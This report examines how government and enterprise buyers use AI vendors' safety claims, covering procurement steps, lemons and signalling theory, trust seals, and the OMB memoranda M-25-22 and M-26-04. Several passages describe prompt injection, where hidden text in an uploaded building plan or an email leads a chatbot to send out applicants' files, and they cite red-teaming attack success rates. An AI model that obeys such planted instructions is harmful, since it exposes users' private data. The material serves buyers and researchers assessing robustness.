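# How Government and Enterprise Buyers Use and Misread AI Vendors' Safety Claims

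## How organisations buy AI and what vendors claim about safety

US governments get most of their artificial intelligence (AI) through procurement, the process of obtaining goods and services from outside suppliers. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) studied seven US cities. Five had no capacity to build AI themselves, and all seven bought it under rules written for all their other purchases, such as school buses. Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

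Buyers can seldom inspect the AI systems they buy, so they rely on vendor safety claims, which are statements by a seller, made in a document, score, certificate or contract, that its system is safe, secure, accurate or trustworthy. How buyers treat these claims matters beyond any single deal, because sellers notice what wins contracts. The question is whether procurement creates demand for adversarial robustness or rewards headline scores. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave. Headline scores are single summary numbers from a benchmark (a standardised test) that sellers quote without the test conditions needed to interpret them.

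### One purchase, from need to renewal

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024. They found that cities tend to follow the same six or so steps when they buy AI through a full competitive process, though few carry them out in exactly the same way.

The permit office starts by describing what it needs. A safety specialist doesn't have to be present, and much of what the staff know about these products comes from sales representatives. In the interviewees' cities, the representatives' demonstrations shaped how the city saw the products' benefits and harms.

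The city next issues a solicitation, usually a request for proposals, which sets out its requirements and invites bids. A procurement specialist typically assembles it from templates, and IT staff contribute technical requirements such as protection against data breaches, ease of use and compatibility with existing software. Some cities now add questions about AI. When they don't, vendors tend not to volunteer the answers. One interviewee, whose team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give residents false information, said that inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

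Cities differ in who reviews vendors' answers. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes the process in San José, where a Digital Privacy Office first grades the risk of each request. The office approves low-risk systems quickly. For high-risk systems, it carries out an impact assessment and has the vendor complete a questionnaire, which the cybersecurity and privacy teams review before testing begins. Other cities treat IT review as optional advice, and departments can buy software without asking anyone.

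Evaluators then score the bids. In one city, about ten employees each gave every vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as "Qualifications of the project team" and "Project plan", then met to pick three finalists for live demonstrations. A vendor gets no extra points for a system that resists attack unless one of the criteria covers it, and writing that criterion takes expertise. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they struggled to set effective evaluation factors for an AI purchase because they lacked technical experts.

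Lawyers and procurement staff negotiate the contract, mostly from standard templates that each side brings. The cities in the interviews had to sign before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall. Once problems appeared in use, several employees regretted terms they had agreed to.

Contract renewal is a buyer's last chance to re-examine a vendor's safety evidence, and it may be years away. Kim and Kesari report that state AI contracts collected by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, ran for seven years on average. They propose the rule "no test, no renewal". Models change much faster than contracts. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with three successors in turn between February and July 2026. The safety evidence a city reads when it signs a contract may therefore describe a model that its chatbot no longer uses.

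Many purchases skip most of these steps. Cheap and free tools cost less than the amount at which competition becomes compulsory, and an employee can often buy them with a city purchasing card. Cities also "piggyback" on contracts that another government has negotiated. More than four in five of the state contracts in the same collection came through a single cooperative programme. Federal emergency-management officials told GAO that using an existing contract let them meet their deadline but left them unable to require testing after the award. Buyers sometimes acquire AI without stating a need for it. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, bought maintenance-tracking software and received a chatbot with it because the vendor offered one as an extra.

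We found no comparable step-by-step evidence for banks or other private buyers, which have no general duty to publish their solicitations, scores or contracts. Evidence from outside the United States is also limited, though Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research on the difficulties that procurement staff in Kenya and Uganda face with AI.

### Where the claims appear

Safety claims reach the buyer in five main forms.

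- A vendor questionnaire is a standard set of questions that a buyer asks sellers to answer before purchase. The best-known American example, the AI FactSheet, has 23 open-ended questions, and the seller decides how much to write under each.
- A system card, or model card, is a developer's document describing a model, its known risks and the results of its evaluations. Anthropic publishes one with each model release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, on subjects from biological weapons to political bias, and the company ran most of the tests itself.
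- A benchmark score reports how a system did on a fixed set of test items. Its meaning depends on the items and the conditions, which sellers often leave out: Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, quote a vendor that offered "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" and did not describe the test.
- A certificate or audit report records an outside assessor's finding that a company follows certain practices. Buyers of AI often rely on SOC 2 reports, which cover a service company's controls over the data it handles, and on certificates against ISO standards. As Kuehnert and colleagues point out, no comparable scheme covers how a model behaves.
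- A contract term turns a claim into an obligation that a court can enforce, such as a minimum standard of data security or a promise to pay if someone sues the city for bias. Such terms are a small part of most contracts. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77 percent were standard boilerplate and 3.0 percent dealt with cybersecurity.

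### The developer, the integrator and the buyer

The company that fills in the city's questionnaire often did not build the model inside its product. A developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. An integrator turns that model into a permit chatbot by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to the city's web pages and perhaps its permit database, and adding filters. A reseller may then sell the chatbot with little change.

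Vendors leave many questions unanswered because they build on other firms' models. Such vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not answer questions about training data, licensing or the model's inner workings because the developer had never given them the information. The researchers describe this as inability rather than unwillingness. Some vendors suggested that the questionnaire should just list common models to choose from, as "everyone is using GPT". That would help a little, because a buyer who knows which model a product uses at least knows which system card to read.

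The system card will not settle the matter, though, because the developer in turn knows little about what the integrator has built. The city runs a specific configuration of the model, which includes the exact version, instructions, filters and connected tools. Results can vary greatly between configurations of one model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as an agent that operates a web browser in its own product, Claude Cowork. Attackers failed in all 129 test scenarios with the strongest safeguards on, but succeeded in 11 with the safeguards off and the model reasoning at length before it acted. An integrator that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 cannot assume that either result applies without testing that agent, and it may lack the staff or the incentive to do so.

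### Four properties behind the word "safe"

A seller who calls the permit chatbot safe could mean that it has any of four properties. These properties fail in different ways, and evidence for one is little evidence for the others.

| Property | What failure would look like | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the vendor's organisation | A thief copies residents' records from the vendor's servers | SOC 2 report, ISO certificate |
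| Accuracy in ordinary use | A resident with an honest question gets the wrong fee or deadline | Accuracy figure, pilot |
| Refusal of harmful requests | The chatbot helps a user who openly asks how to forge a permit | Share of harmful test requests refused |
| Adversarial robustness | Hidden text in an uploaded building plan makes the chatbot send out another applicant's file | Attack success rate |

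Buyers can most easily confuse refusal with robustness, since both concern bad behaviour by the model. A refusal test mostly uses requests whose harm is apparent, while a robustness test uses an attacker who disguises the request or never talks to the chatbot. The building plan in the table is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system processes for an innocent user. The danger grows when a system can both read private data and take actions, because the hidden instructions can make the system use both abilities together.

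Testers measure robustness by red-teaming, which means having people or programs try to make the system fail. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of deliberate attempts that make the system do something it should refuse or avoid, under a stated test set-up and number of tries. The number of tries matters because real attackers can try again, and a system with a low success rate per attempt can still have a high one over many attempts.

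The same system can differ widely on the four properties. Suppose, for example, that an integrator with a clean SOC 2 report and a respectable accuracy figure built the city's assistant on Claude Opus 4.6 and let it operate a computer to fill in forms in the city's old permit software. The refusal evidence would look excellent, because Anthropic reported in the model's February 2026 system card that it responded harmlessly to 99.64 percent of plainly harmful requests in seven languages.

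The same document has results for prompt injection. Anthropic used an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks as it goes. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on, a single attempt succeeded 9.7 percent of the time. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 57.1 percent of cases. In a coding environment, however, it never succeeded, even with 200 attempts and no extra safeguards.

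The figures 99.64, 9.7, 57.1 and 0 percent are all true of one model, and a seller could quote any of them. A buyer cannot calculate one from another. If each attempt had an independent 9.7 percent chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual figure of 57.1 percent suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed every time in others.

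Anthropic notes that rates in real deployments would likely be lower than 57.1 percent, because the attacker had optimised its methods against Claude and the model was always able to find the planted instructions, so the figure is not a forecast for a real city. It also warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", because a model may withstand old attacks and fall to new ones.

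Newer models do much better. In a similar computer-use test of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic found that the attacker broke only one of 14 scenarios. On a separate benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several developers, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time. The figures for Meta's Muse Spark and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were 16.5, 20.0 and 43.9 percent. The comparison comes from Anthropic, whose model did best, and all these models have newer rivals by now, but the differences are large enough that a buyer's choice of model could matter a good deal. Choosing well does not eliminate the risk, however. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

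Vendors also have an incentive not to publish numbers like these. A cautious buyer who read the 57.1 percent figure in February might have turned to a competitor that published no such figure, and ended up with a weaker system.

### What demand for robustness would look like

If procurement creates demand for robustness, there should be evidence of it in the purchase. The city would ask for attack success rates on the configuration it intends to run, with the number of attempts stated, and would give the answer some weight in its scoring. The contract would include a right to test, and someone would use it before renewal.

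Good general advice on buying AI can still overlook deliberate attacks. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement*, a one-page guide for public buyers from a non-profit group, recommends paid pilots, criteria weighted before anyone reads the proposals, renewals that depend on performance, and real-world data in place of "controlled-environment benchmarks". These steps make buyers less reliant on headline scores. But none of the guide's suggested questions for vendors concerns deliberate attacks, and a pilot with honest users mostly measures accuracy in ordinary use. A city could follow all of the guide's advice and still not know how an AI system would respond to hidden text in a building plan.

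A buyer who wanted to ask for a test would also have trouble specifying which one. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency responsible for measurement standards, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist because AI services are so varied and complex.

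## What economic theory predicts when buyers cannot observe safety

A city that can't specify a test for hidden instructions in a building plan can't tell whether a permit chatbot would resist them, but the vendor may know. Economists call it information asymmetry when a seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer does. They worked out much of what follows from it between 1970 and 1991. None of the classic papers concerns AI, so predictions about AI purchasing are inferences from them. These inferences rest on assumptions that fit some vendors better than others.

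### Markets where quality is hidden

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can shrink a market. Buyers know the average quality of the cars on sale but can't judge any single car, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, who keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw, a process economists call adverse selection.

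When buyers cannot observe quality, trade can stop entirely. In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer, so every car would sell if buyers could observe quality. When they can't, only owners of cars with quality up to p will sell at a price p. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, for which buyers would pay only 0.75p, so no car sells at any price.

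As an invented example, suppose a robust permit chatbot costs 120 to supply and is worth 160 to a city, while a fragile one costs 80 and is worth 90. If a share q of the chatbots on offer is robust and cities can't tell which, the average chatbot is worth 90 + 70q, and competition between buyers pushes the price up to that amount. Vendors of robust chatbots cover their costs only if 90 + 70q is at least 120, so q must be at least 3/7, or about 43 percent.

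If 40 percent of systems were robust, cities would pay 118. Robust vendors would lose 2 on every sale and leave the market, although each of their systems would have created a surplus of 40. The remaining fragile systems would sell for 90 and create a surplus of 10 each. Akerlof counted these lost sales as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

Real AI markets could turn out worse than this example because an AI vendor decides how much to spend on hardening its product, while the car owners in Akerlof's model can't change the cars they have. When robust and fragile versions sell for the same price, a vendor saves 40 by supplying the fragile one, so even a market where 90 percent of products start out robust could deteriorate.

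The problem is different when the integrator doesn't know how robust its own product is either. In Akerlof's model, trade continues when buyer and seller are equally ignorant, so the integrator stays in business, but buyers don't pay it extra for robustness.

### What a test or certificate adds

Suppose cities can now see whether a system has passed a test, and robust systems still make up 40 percent of those on offer. Suppose also that 95 percent of robust systems pass, but so do 80 percent of fragile ones, perhaps because the test uses old, published attacks. Out of 100 systems, 38 robust and 48 fragile ones pass, so a passing system has a 44 percent chance of being robust. If the test were stronger, so that 90 percent of robust systems and 20 percent of fragile ones passed, that chance would rise to 75 percent, because 36 robust and 12 fragile systems would pass.

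| What the city knows | Chance that the system is robust | What the city will pay | Robust vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 118 | −2 |
| It passed the weak test | 44% | 120.9 | 0.9 |
| It passed the strong test | 75% | 142.5 | 22.5 |

The weak test keeps robust vendors in the market only if it is almost free. A testing cost above about 0.9 per sale would drive them out again. Robust systems pass the weak test more often than the strong one, but how many fragile systems fail matters most. A buyer who sees only the word "passed" doesn't learn how many failed.

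Even the strong test may not give vendors a reason to build robust systems. Suppose a fragile system that fails the test still sells for 90, and a vendor whose robust system fails withdraws it at no cost. Under the strong test, a vendor can expect to earn a little over 20 from either kind of system. Under the weak test, it can expect less than 1 from a robust system and about 35 from a fragile one.

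In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) argues that buyers can infer quality from a costly step that sellers choose to take, such as a job applicant's education, only if the step costs good sellers less than bad ones. In his example, education costs the less productive applicants twice as much as the more productive ones. An employer can then set an education requirement that only the more productive applicants find worth meeting.

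Spence's condition is hard to meet in the chatbot example. If a certificate separated the two types perfectly, certified systems would sell for 160 and the rest for 90. A robust vendor would pay up to 40 for the certificate, and a fragile vendor would pay up to 70, since its profit would rise from 10 to 80. The certificate therefore works only if it costs robust vendors less than 40 and fragile vendors more than 70. A rigorous attack test might meet that condition. An audit of office procedures probably wouldn't, because it would cost both types of vendor about the same.

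Spence also showed that a requirement can persist even when it is uninformative. If employers assume the worst about anyone without a qualification, every applicant may find it worth getting, and employers then learn nothing from it. A certificate could become standard in AI tenders in the same way.

Employers in Spence's model correct their mistakes over time because they see how new staff perform. Cities get much less feedback about a chatbot's robustness, since a fragile system looks like a good purchase if nobody attacks it or nobody notices a successful attack.

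### Why sellers might disclose everything

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the far more hopeful conclusion that sellers who can't lie will disclose their true quality. Grossman's example is a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Sellers who foresee this reasoning give the true number.

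Among chatbot vendors, the most robust would publish its attack success rate first. The next best would then publish so that buyers didn't group it with the worse ones, and so on until only the worst vendor stayed silent. This wouldn't require a disclosure law, but buyers would have to assume that a silent vendor had the worst possible rate, and not punish a vendor for publishing frank figures.

Grossman's argument applies only to claims that buyers can check cheaply after the sale. Anyone can count apples, but checking an attack success rate takes skilled attackers and access to the configuration in question. Grossman excluded claims too vague to verify, such as a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An accuracy figure from an undescribed internal test is closer to the doctor's claim than to a count of apples. Grossman also warned that the result fails when disclosure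 is costly.

A buyer can safely assume the worst about a silent seller only if the seller also knows how safe its product is, and some integrators don't. A vendor with bad results can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that doesn't know. This also gives vendors a reason not to run tests whose results they might have to disclose.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) derives Grossman's result for a salesman with many facts about a product, then shows that if the buyer can take in only a few of them, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A headline score is the extreme case, in which the buyer takes in one number. A seller of the assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 would quote its near-perfect refusal score and leave out the prompt-injection results.

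The buyer in Milgrom's model infers that whatever the salesman left out is less favourable, but can't tell how much less. A vendor with good results throughout may therefore look the same as one with a single good result.

Specific questions help with this. Grossman noted that when only a few facts matter, the buyer can ask for them. A vendor can answer "describe your approach to safety" at length without revealing anything damaging, but the buyer will more easily notice if it doesn't answer "what was the attack success rate over 200 attempts on this configuration, and who measured it?" Grossman thought broad legal duties to disclose could backfire, because sellers afraid of lawsuits bury the important facts among irrelevant ones. A buyer with a 190-page system card may face a similar problem, whatever the developer's reason for writing it.

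### When buyers reward what they can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered what happens when someone has several tasks and the person paying can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the tested skills. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina went further and gave pupils the answers.

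In the paper's starkest result, a builder renovating a house will put in a certain amount of effort for a flat fee and doesn't mind how it is divided between tasks. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how careful it is, and careless work is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the builder puts all the effort into speed. The owner therefore does best to pay only the flat fee, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

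A tender that gives points for accuracy and none for robustness offers a bonus of this kind. Taken literally, the result implies that vendors would abandon robustness altogether, but that depends on the assumption that effort moves freely between the two tasks. In a more general version, if the buyer can measure accuracy perfectly and robustness not at all, the best reward for accuracy is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

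B₁ is the value to the buyer of a little more effort on accuracy, and B₂ is the same for robustness. C₁₂ is how much work on one raises the cost of further work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further robustness work rises. The buyer should reward accuracy less, or even penalise it, if accuracy work makes robustness harder to achieve (C₁₂ is positive), and reward it more if accuracy work makes robustness easier (C₁₂ is negative).

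It isn't clear which case describes AI. A model that follows its integrator's instructions more reliably may be both safer and more useful. But connecting a chatbot to the permit database makes the chatbot more useful and also gives an attacker more to steal.

Public buyers have to compare bids, so they can't simply copy the flat fee. The closest alternative would be to require a minimum accuracy and give no points for exceeding it. The other solution is better measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that penalties for delay are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, but surprisingly rare in home renovation.

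### Web trust seals as a test of the theory

Adverse selection is difficult to study because researchers, like buyers, usually can't see the hidden quality. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examines a market where they could. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of websites' privacy practices, charged sites up to $7,999 a year for a seal and relied mostly on the sites' self-assessments. The security company SiteAdvisor was separately running automated tests of sites. It entered a new email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

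Edelman combined SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million popular sites with TRUSTe's list of certified sites. SiteAdvisor's ratings marked 50 of the 924 certified sites (5.4 percent) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the roughly 528,000 uncertified sites.

A certificate is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Even the weak chatbot test meets that condition, but TRUSTe's seal did not. Edelman found that 0.38 percent of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17 percent of trustworthy ones. The result held after he controlled for popularity and type of site, and it held among complex sites, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

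The seal seems to have become less informative as it spread. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. However, Edelman had to judge the earlier sites by their later behaviour. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that worse sites could profit from it because users were slow to learn.

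A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites among the 287 it certified, though the difference from uncertified sites wasn't statistically significant. Its detailed reviews created a backlog, few sites joined, and it eventually stopped taking applications for its privacy seal.

One weakness of the study is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Another is that SiteAdvisor penalised heavy emailing and adware, which TRUSTe's rules largely allowed. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12 percent of applicants on average failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures suggest that TRUSTe did some checking, but they don't show that its members were better than other sites.

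A later case supports Edelman's view that the checks were lax. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and the case was settled with a final order in March 2015 (FTC, 2015). The effect may not be the same size for AI, because procurement staff may well read a certificate more carefully than a shopper looks at a seal.

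The incentive behind it could carry over to AI, though. TRUSTe earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, made a related argument about government security evaluations in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated products that it would rely on. Under the later European scheme and its international successor, the Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories to do the evaluations, so they had a reason to look for the most lenient laboratory. AI vendors who choose and pay their own red-teamers have the same reason to look for lenient ones.

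### How the market could repair itself

Most markets with hidden quality don't collapse, and Akerlof's paper ends by describing institutions that prevent it, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Several of these could work for AI, and so could repeat business. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models how repeat business can sustain quality. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises that model as showing that prices above cost make sellers willing to maintain high quality for the sake of future profits.

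How well the prospect of renewal keeps vendors honest depends on how likely buyers are to find out what they bought and how soon they can leave. Suppose a city pays 160 for a system that it believes is robust. An honest vendor earns 40 on each contract. A vendor that secretly supplies a fragile version earns 80, but loses the city at renewal if the city finds out. If vendors discount future profits at 10 percent a year and contracts can be renewed indefinitely, honesty is more profitable under annual contracts when the city has more than a 10 percent chance of finding out before each renewal. Under seven-year contracts, the average length of the state contracts Kim and Kesari describe, that chance has to be more than about 95 percent.

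Reputation makes the penalty larger, because one buyer's discovery can drive away the vendor's other customers. A developer that sells one model to thousands of organisations has much more to lose than a small reseller, especially when outsiders publish comparisons of attack success rates. But TRUSTe's history shows that a company may choose to exploit its good reputation rather than protect it.

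Liability could be even more powerful. Grossman showed that a seller who can't prove quality can offer a warranty against a failure that is easy to observe. Suppose the whole difference of 70 in value between the two chatbots comes from expected losses to attackers. If the vendor had to cover those losses, a fragile system would cost it 150 to supply (80 plus 70) and a robust one 120, so it would choose the robust one without any test.

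But Grossman assumed that the buyer can't affect the chance of failure, and a city can do so by connecting its chatbot to more databases. For a warranty to work, the vendor and buyer would also have to agree that an attack had happened and whose fault it was. Grossman was surprised that warranties weren't more common, and remarked that people can buy theft insurance but not from the company that sells them a burglar alarm. AI vendors' contracts will show whether they offer such warranties.

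The remaining hope is that expert buyers can identify robust systems by testing them. Akerlof pointed out that merchants who can recognise quality can profit from the gap between what buyers would pay and what sellers would accept. In the chatbot example, that gap is 40 for each robust system, so testing is worthwhile if it costs less than 40 per system bought. A national agency or large bank can spread the cost over many purchases, but a small city usually can't.

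Expert buyers can help other buyers of software, whereas an expert who picks out the good used cars leaves worse ones for everyone else. A vendor that hardens its model for a demanding bank can sell the improved model to a small city at little extra cost. The city benefits only if it gets the same protections, and its configuration may lack the bank's filters or have riskier tools. Each large buyer also has some reason to wait for another to pay for the testing.

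### Where optimists and pessimists would expect different evidence

Both sides can accept all of these models. They disagree about whether buyers can detect fragile systems often enough, and punish their sellers heavily enough, for the repairs to work.

| What to observe | If the market repairs itself | If hidden quality wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' silence about attacks | Buyers mark it down, and it becomes rare | It costs vendors nothing and stays common |
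| Contract awards | Robust systems win more often, or at higher prices, than fragile ones with similar accuracy | Accuracy and price decide, whatever the robustness |
| Certificates | Certified systems resist attacks better than uncertified ones | They do no better, and get worse as the certificate spreads |
| Liability | Vendors of robust systems offer to cover losses from attacks | Vendors of all kinds refuse |
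| Renewals after a known failure | Buyers leave or demand new tests | Buyers renew on the old terms |
| Results on attacks that vendors haven't seen | They improve along with headline scores | Headline scores improve and these lag behind |

The timing of robustness improvements would help show whether the optimists are right about procurement, particularly if vendors strengthened specific protections soon after large buyers asked for them. Improvement alone wouldn't prove them right, because developers may also harden their models in response to regulation, consumer pressure or their own concern about misuse.

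## What government procurement rules ask vendors to show

If vendors harden their systems when large buyers ask them to, the US federal government should have more influence than any other customer. According to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the government is the world's largest purchaser of goods and services, and its requirements can affect how companies develop products.

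The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the rules for what those agencies ask of AI vendors. Of its two most important memoranda on the subject, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers how agencies should test AI and write contracts for it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, covers the documents that agencies must request from vendors of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Neither requires a vendor to show how well its system resists attack. An earlier memorandum required some vendors to hand over red-teaming results, but OMB rescinded it in April 2025.

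### Testing before and after the award

Under M-25-22, agencies evaluating bids must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" to learn what they can and can't do. OMB also advises agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use and to consider building a test environment on their own networks. An agency that does all this should learn more than it would from watching a sales representative's demonstration.

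The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the system after the award, for example every quarter. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must choose the data itself. The vendor should have no access to that data, which should be as similar as possible to what the system handles in use. The vendor must give the agency enough access and time to finish the evaluation. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must watch the testing closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable".

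These are good rules for measuring accuracy. A vendor that has seen the test questions can train its system to answer them, so scores on hidden questions are more trustworthy. The reproducibility rule also guards against headline scores like the accuracy claim that Kuehnert and colleagues quote, which rests on an undescribed internal test that nobody could repeat.

The same rules work less well for robustness, because attacks are rare in ordinary data. Suppose that one in every 100,000 documents an agency receives contains hidden instructions. A representative test set of 1,000 documents would have a 99 percent chance of containing no attacks, so a system that follows hidden instructions could still get a perfect score.

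Agencies can add attacks to their test data, and M-25-22 gives them the access they would need. But OMB doesn't tell them to, and many agencies lack the specialists to do it. If the vendor runs the attacks instead, it would have to report the exact configuration, the attack method and the number of attempts for the result to be reproducible. An agency that required these details would get much better evidence than most buyers get.

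OMB also encourages agencies to pay vendors for good performance, but warns them to check first that the metrics match the outcomes they want. An agency with no measure of robustness could follow this advice and still create the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

### What M-25-22 leaves out

M-25-22 does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that forms part of a national security system. It also excludes AI that agencies buy for basic research and AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work.

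The exclusion most likely to matter for everyday purchases covers any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. Agencies have to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably be exempt, unless the agency uses it mainly for its AI features.

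This test makes sense for spelling correction but is a poor guide to exposure to attack. An office package might include an assistant that reads incoming email and can send replies. The package could well be exempt because it is widely available and has many other uses, yet anyone who can email the agency can try to plant instructions for the assistant. The maintenance-tracking software that the General Services Administration (GSA) bought, which came with a chatbot as an extra, might be exempt for the same reasons.

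Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Its vendors must supply enough information for the agency to complete an impact assessment. But the definition is based on the system's purpose and doesn't cover what an attacker could make it do, so a chatbot that only answers questions about permits may fall below the threshold even if it can open applicants' files.

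### Documents about truthfulness and neutrality

M-26-04 has the narrower purpose of implementing *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The order contains two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, is that an LLM should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is that its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers.

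Agencies must request four things from every LLM vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer usually distinguishes appropriate uses of the model from inappropriate ones
- a model card, system card or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

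The card is the only one of these likely to contain test results. OMB notes that cards often include benchmark scores, summaries of training, and known risks with the steps taken against them, but it sets no minimum content. Anthropic's 190-page system card for Claude Opus 5, with its prompt-injection results, would meet the requirement, but it seems a short card with a few headline scores would too. Crowell & Moring observe that many developers already publish at least some of this information, so agencies may learn little from the minimum tier that they couldn't have looked up.

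An agency that wants more can use an optional "enhanced" tier of 12 items. They include the system's standing instructions, the types of output its safety filters block, any training that took place abroad, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. Another item is the use of red-teaming to protect against "incidents of bias in generated output". This is the only place in either memorandum where an agency might ask a vendor about red-teaming.

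One of the 12 items could help agencies assess robustness, though OMB wrote it for another purpose. Agencies can use it to ask vendors that did not develop the LLM which controls they have added, such as filters, instructions or further training. The answer would describe part of the configuration the agency will run, which the developer's system card cannot do.

M-26-04 also covers some products that M-25-22 exempts. It applies to any LLM that an agency procures, and agencies must ask about LLMs inside other software. The office package with the email assistant would therefore need a card, although M-25-22 might not require anyone to test it. The main exceptions to M-26-04 are national security systems, models under a free open-source licence, and AI that contractors use incidentally for administrative work.

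OMB's memorandum has little to do with attackers, even in its example of an LLM that summarises cybersecurity incidents for a security team. OMB comments that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for this tool. But the tool may read messages and files written by hackers, who have an obvious reason to hide instructions in them, and OMB doesn't mention this risk.

### What happens to a vendor that doesn't comply

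Agencies should state in the contract that the relevant transparency requirements are "material to eligibility and payment". A requirement is material if it could influence the government's decision to pay. This wording makes it easier for an agency to terminate the contract if a vendor breaches a requirement and refuses to correct the breach. Crowell & Moring warn of other consequences, including exclusion from future contracts and liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain government money by making false claims.

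Materiality makes lying riskier for vendors, but Grossman's argument also depends on buyers assuming the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. A vendor risks serious penalties if it invents a benchmark score in its card. But if it reports its accuracy truthfully and omits its attack results, it has complied with M-26-04 and loses nothing unless the agency notices the omission and holds it against the vendor.

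A footnote in M-26-04 allows agencies to use the disclosures more broadly when comparing bids, provided that the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. An agency could therefore announce that it will give points for attack success rates in the system card, and none to a vendor whose card omits them. It would have to decide this before seeing the bids.

M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so a vendor deciding whether to invest in new kinds of evidence can't be sure that agencies will still want that evidence afterward. M-25-22 has no expiry date.

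Neither memorandum appears to have changed by December 2026. *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (OECD, 2026), a July entry in an international policy database, describes M-25-22 as the source of federal procurement requirements. In October, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with M-26-04 was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also gave them templates for choosing transparency requirements, writing solicitations and drafting contracts. These templates could influence what vendors are told more than the memorandum itself does. As Harper describes them, they cover the two principles, though each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of a purchase.

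### Where the two memoranda mention attacks

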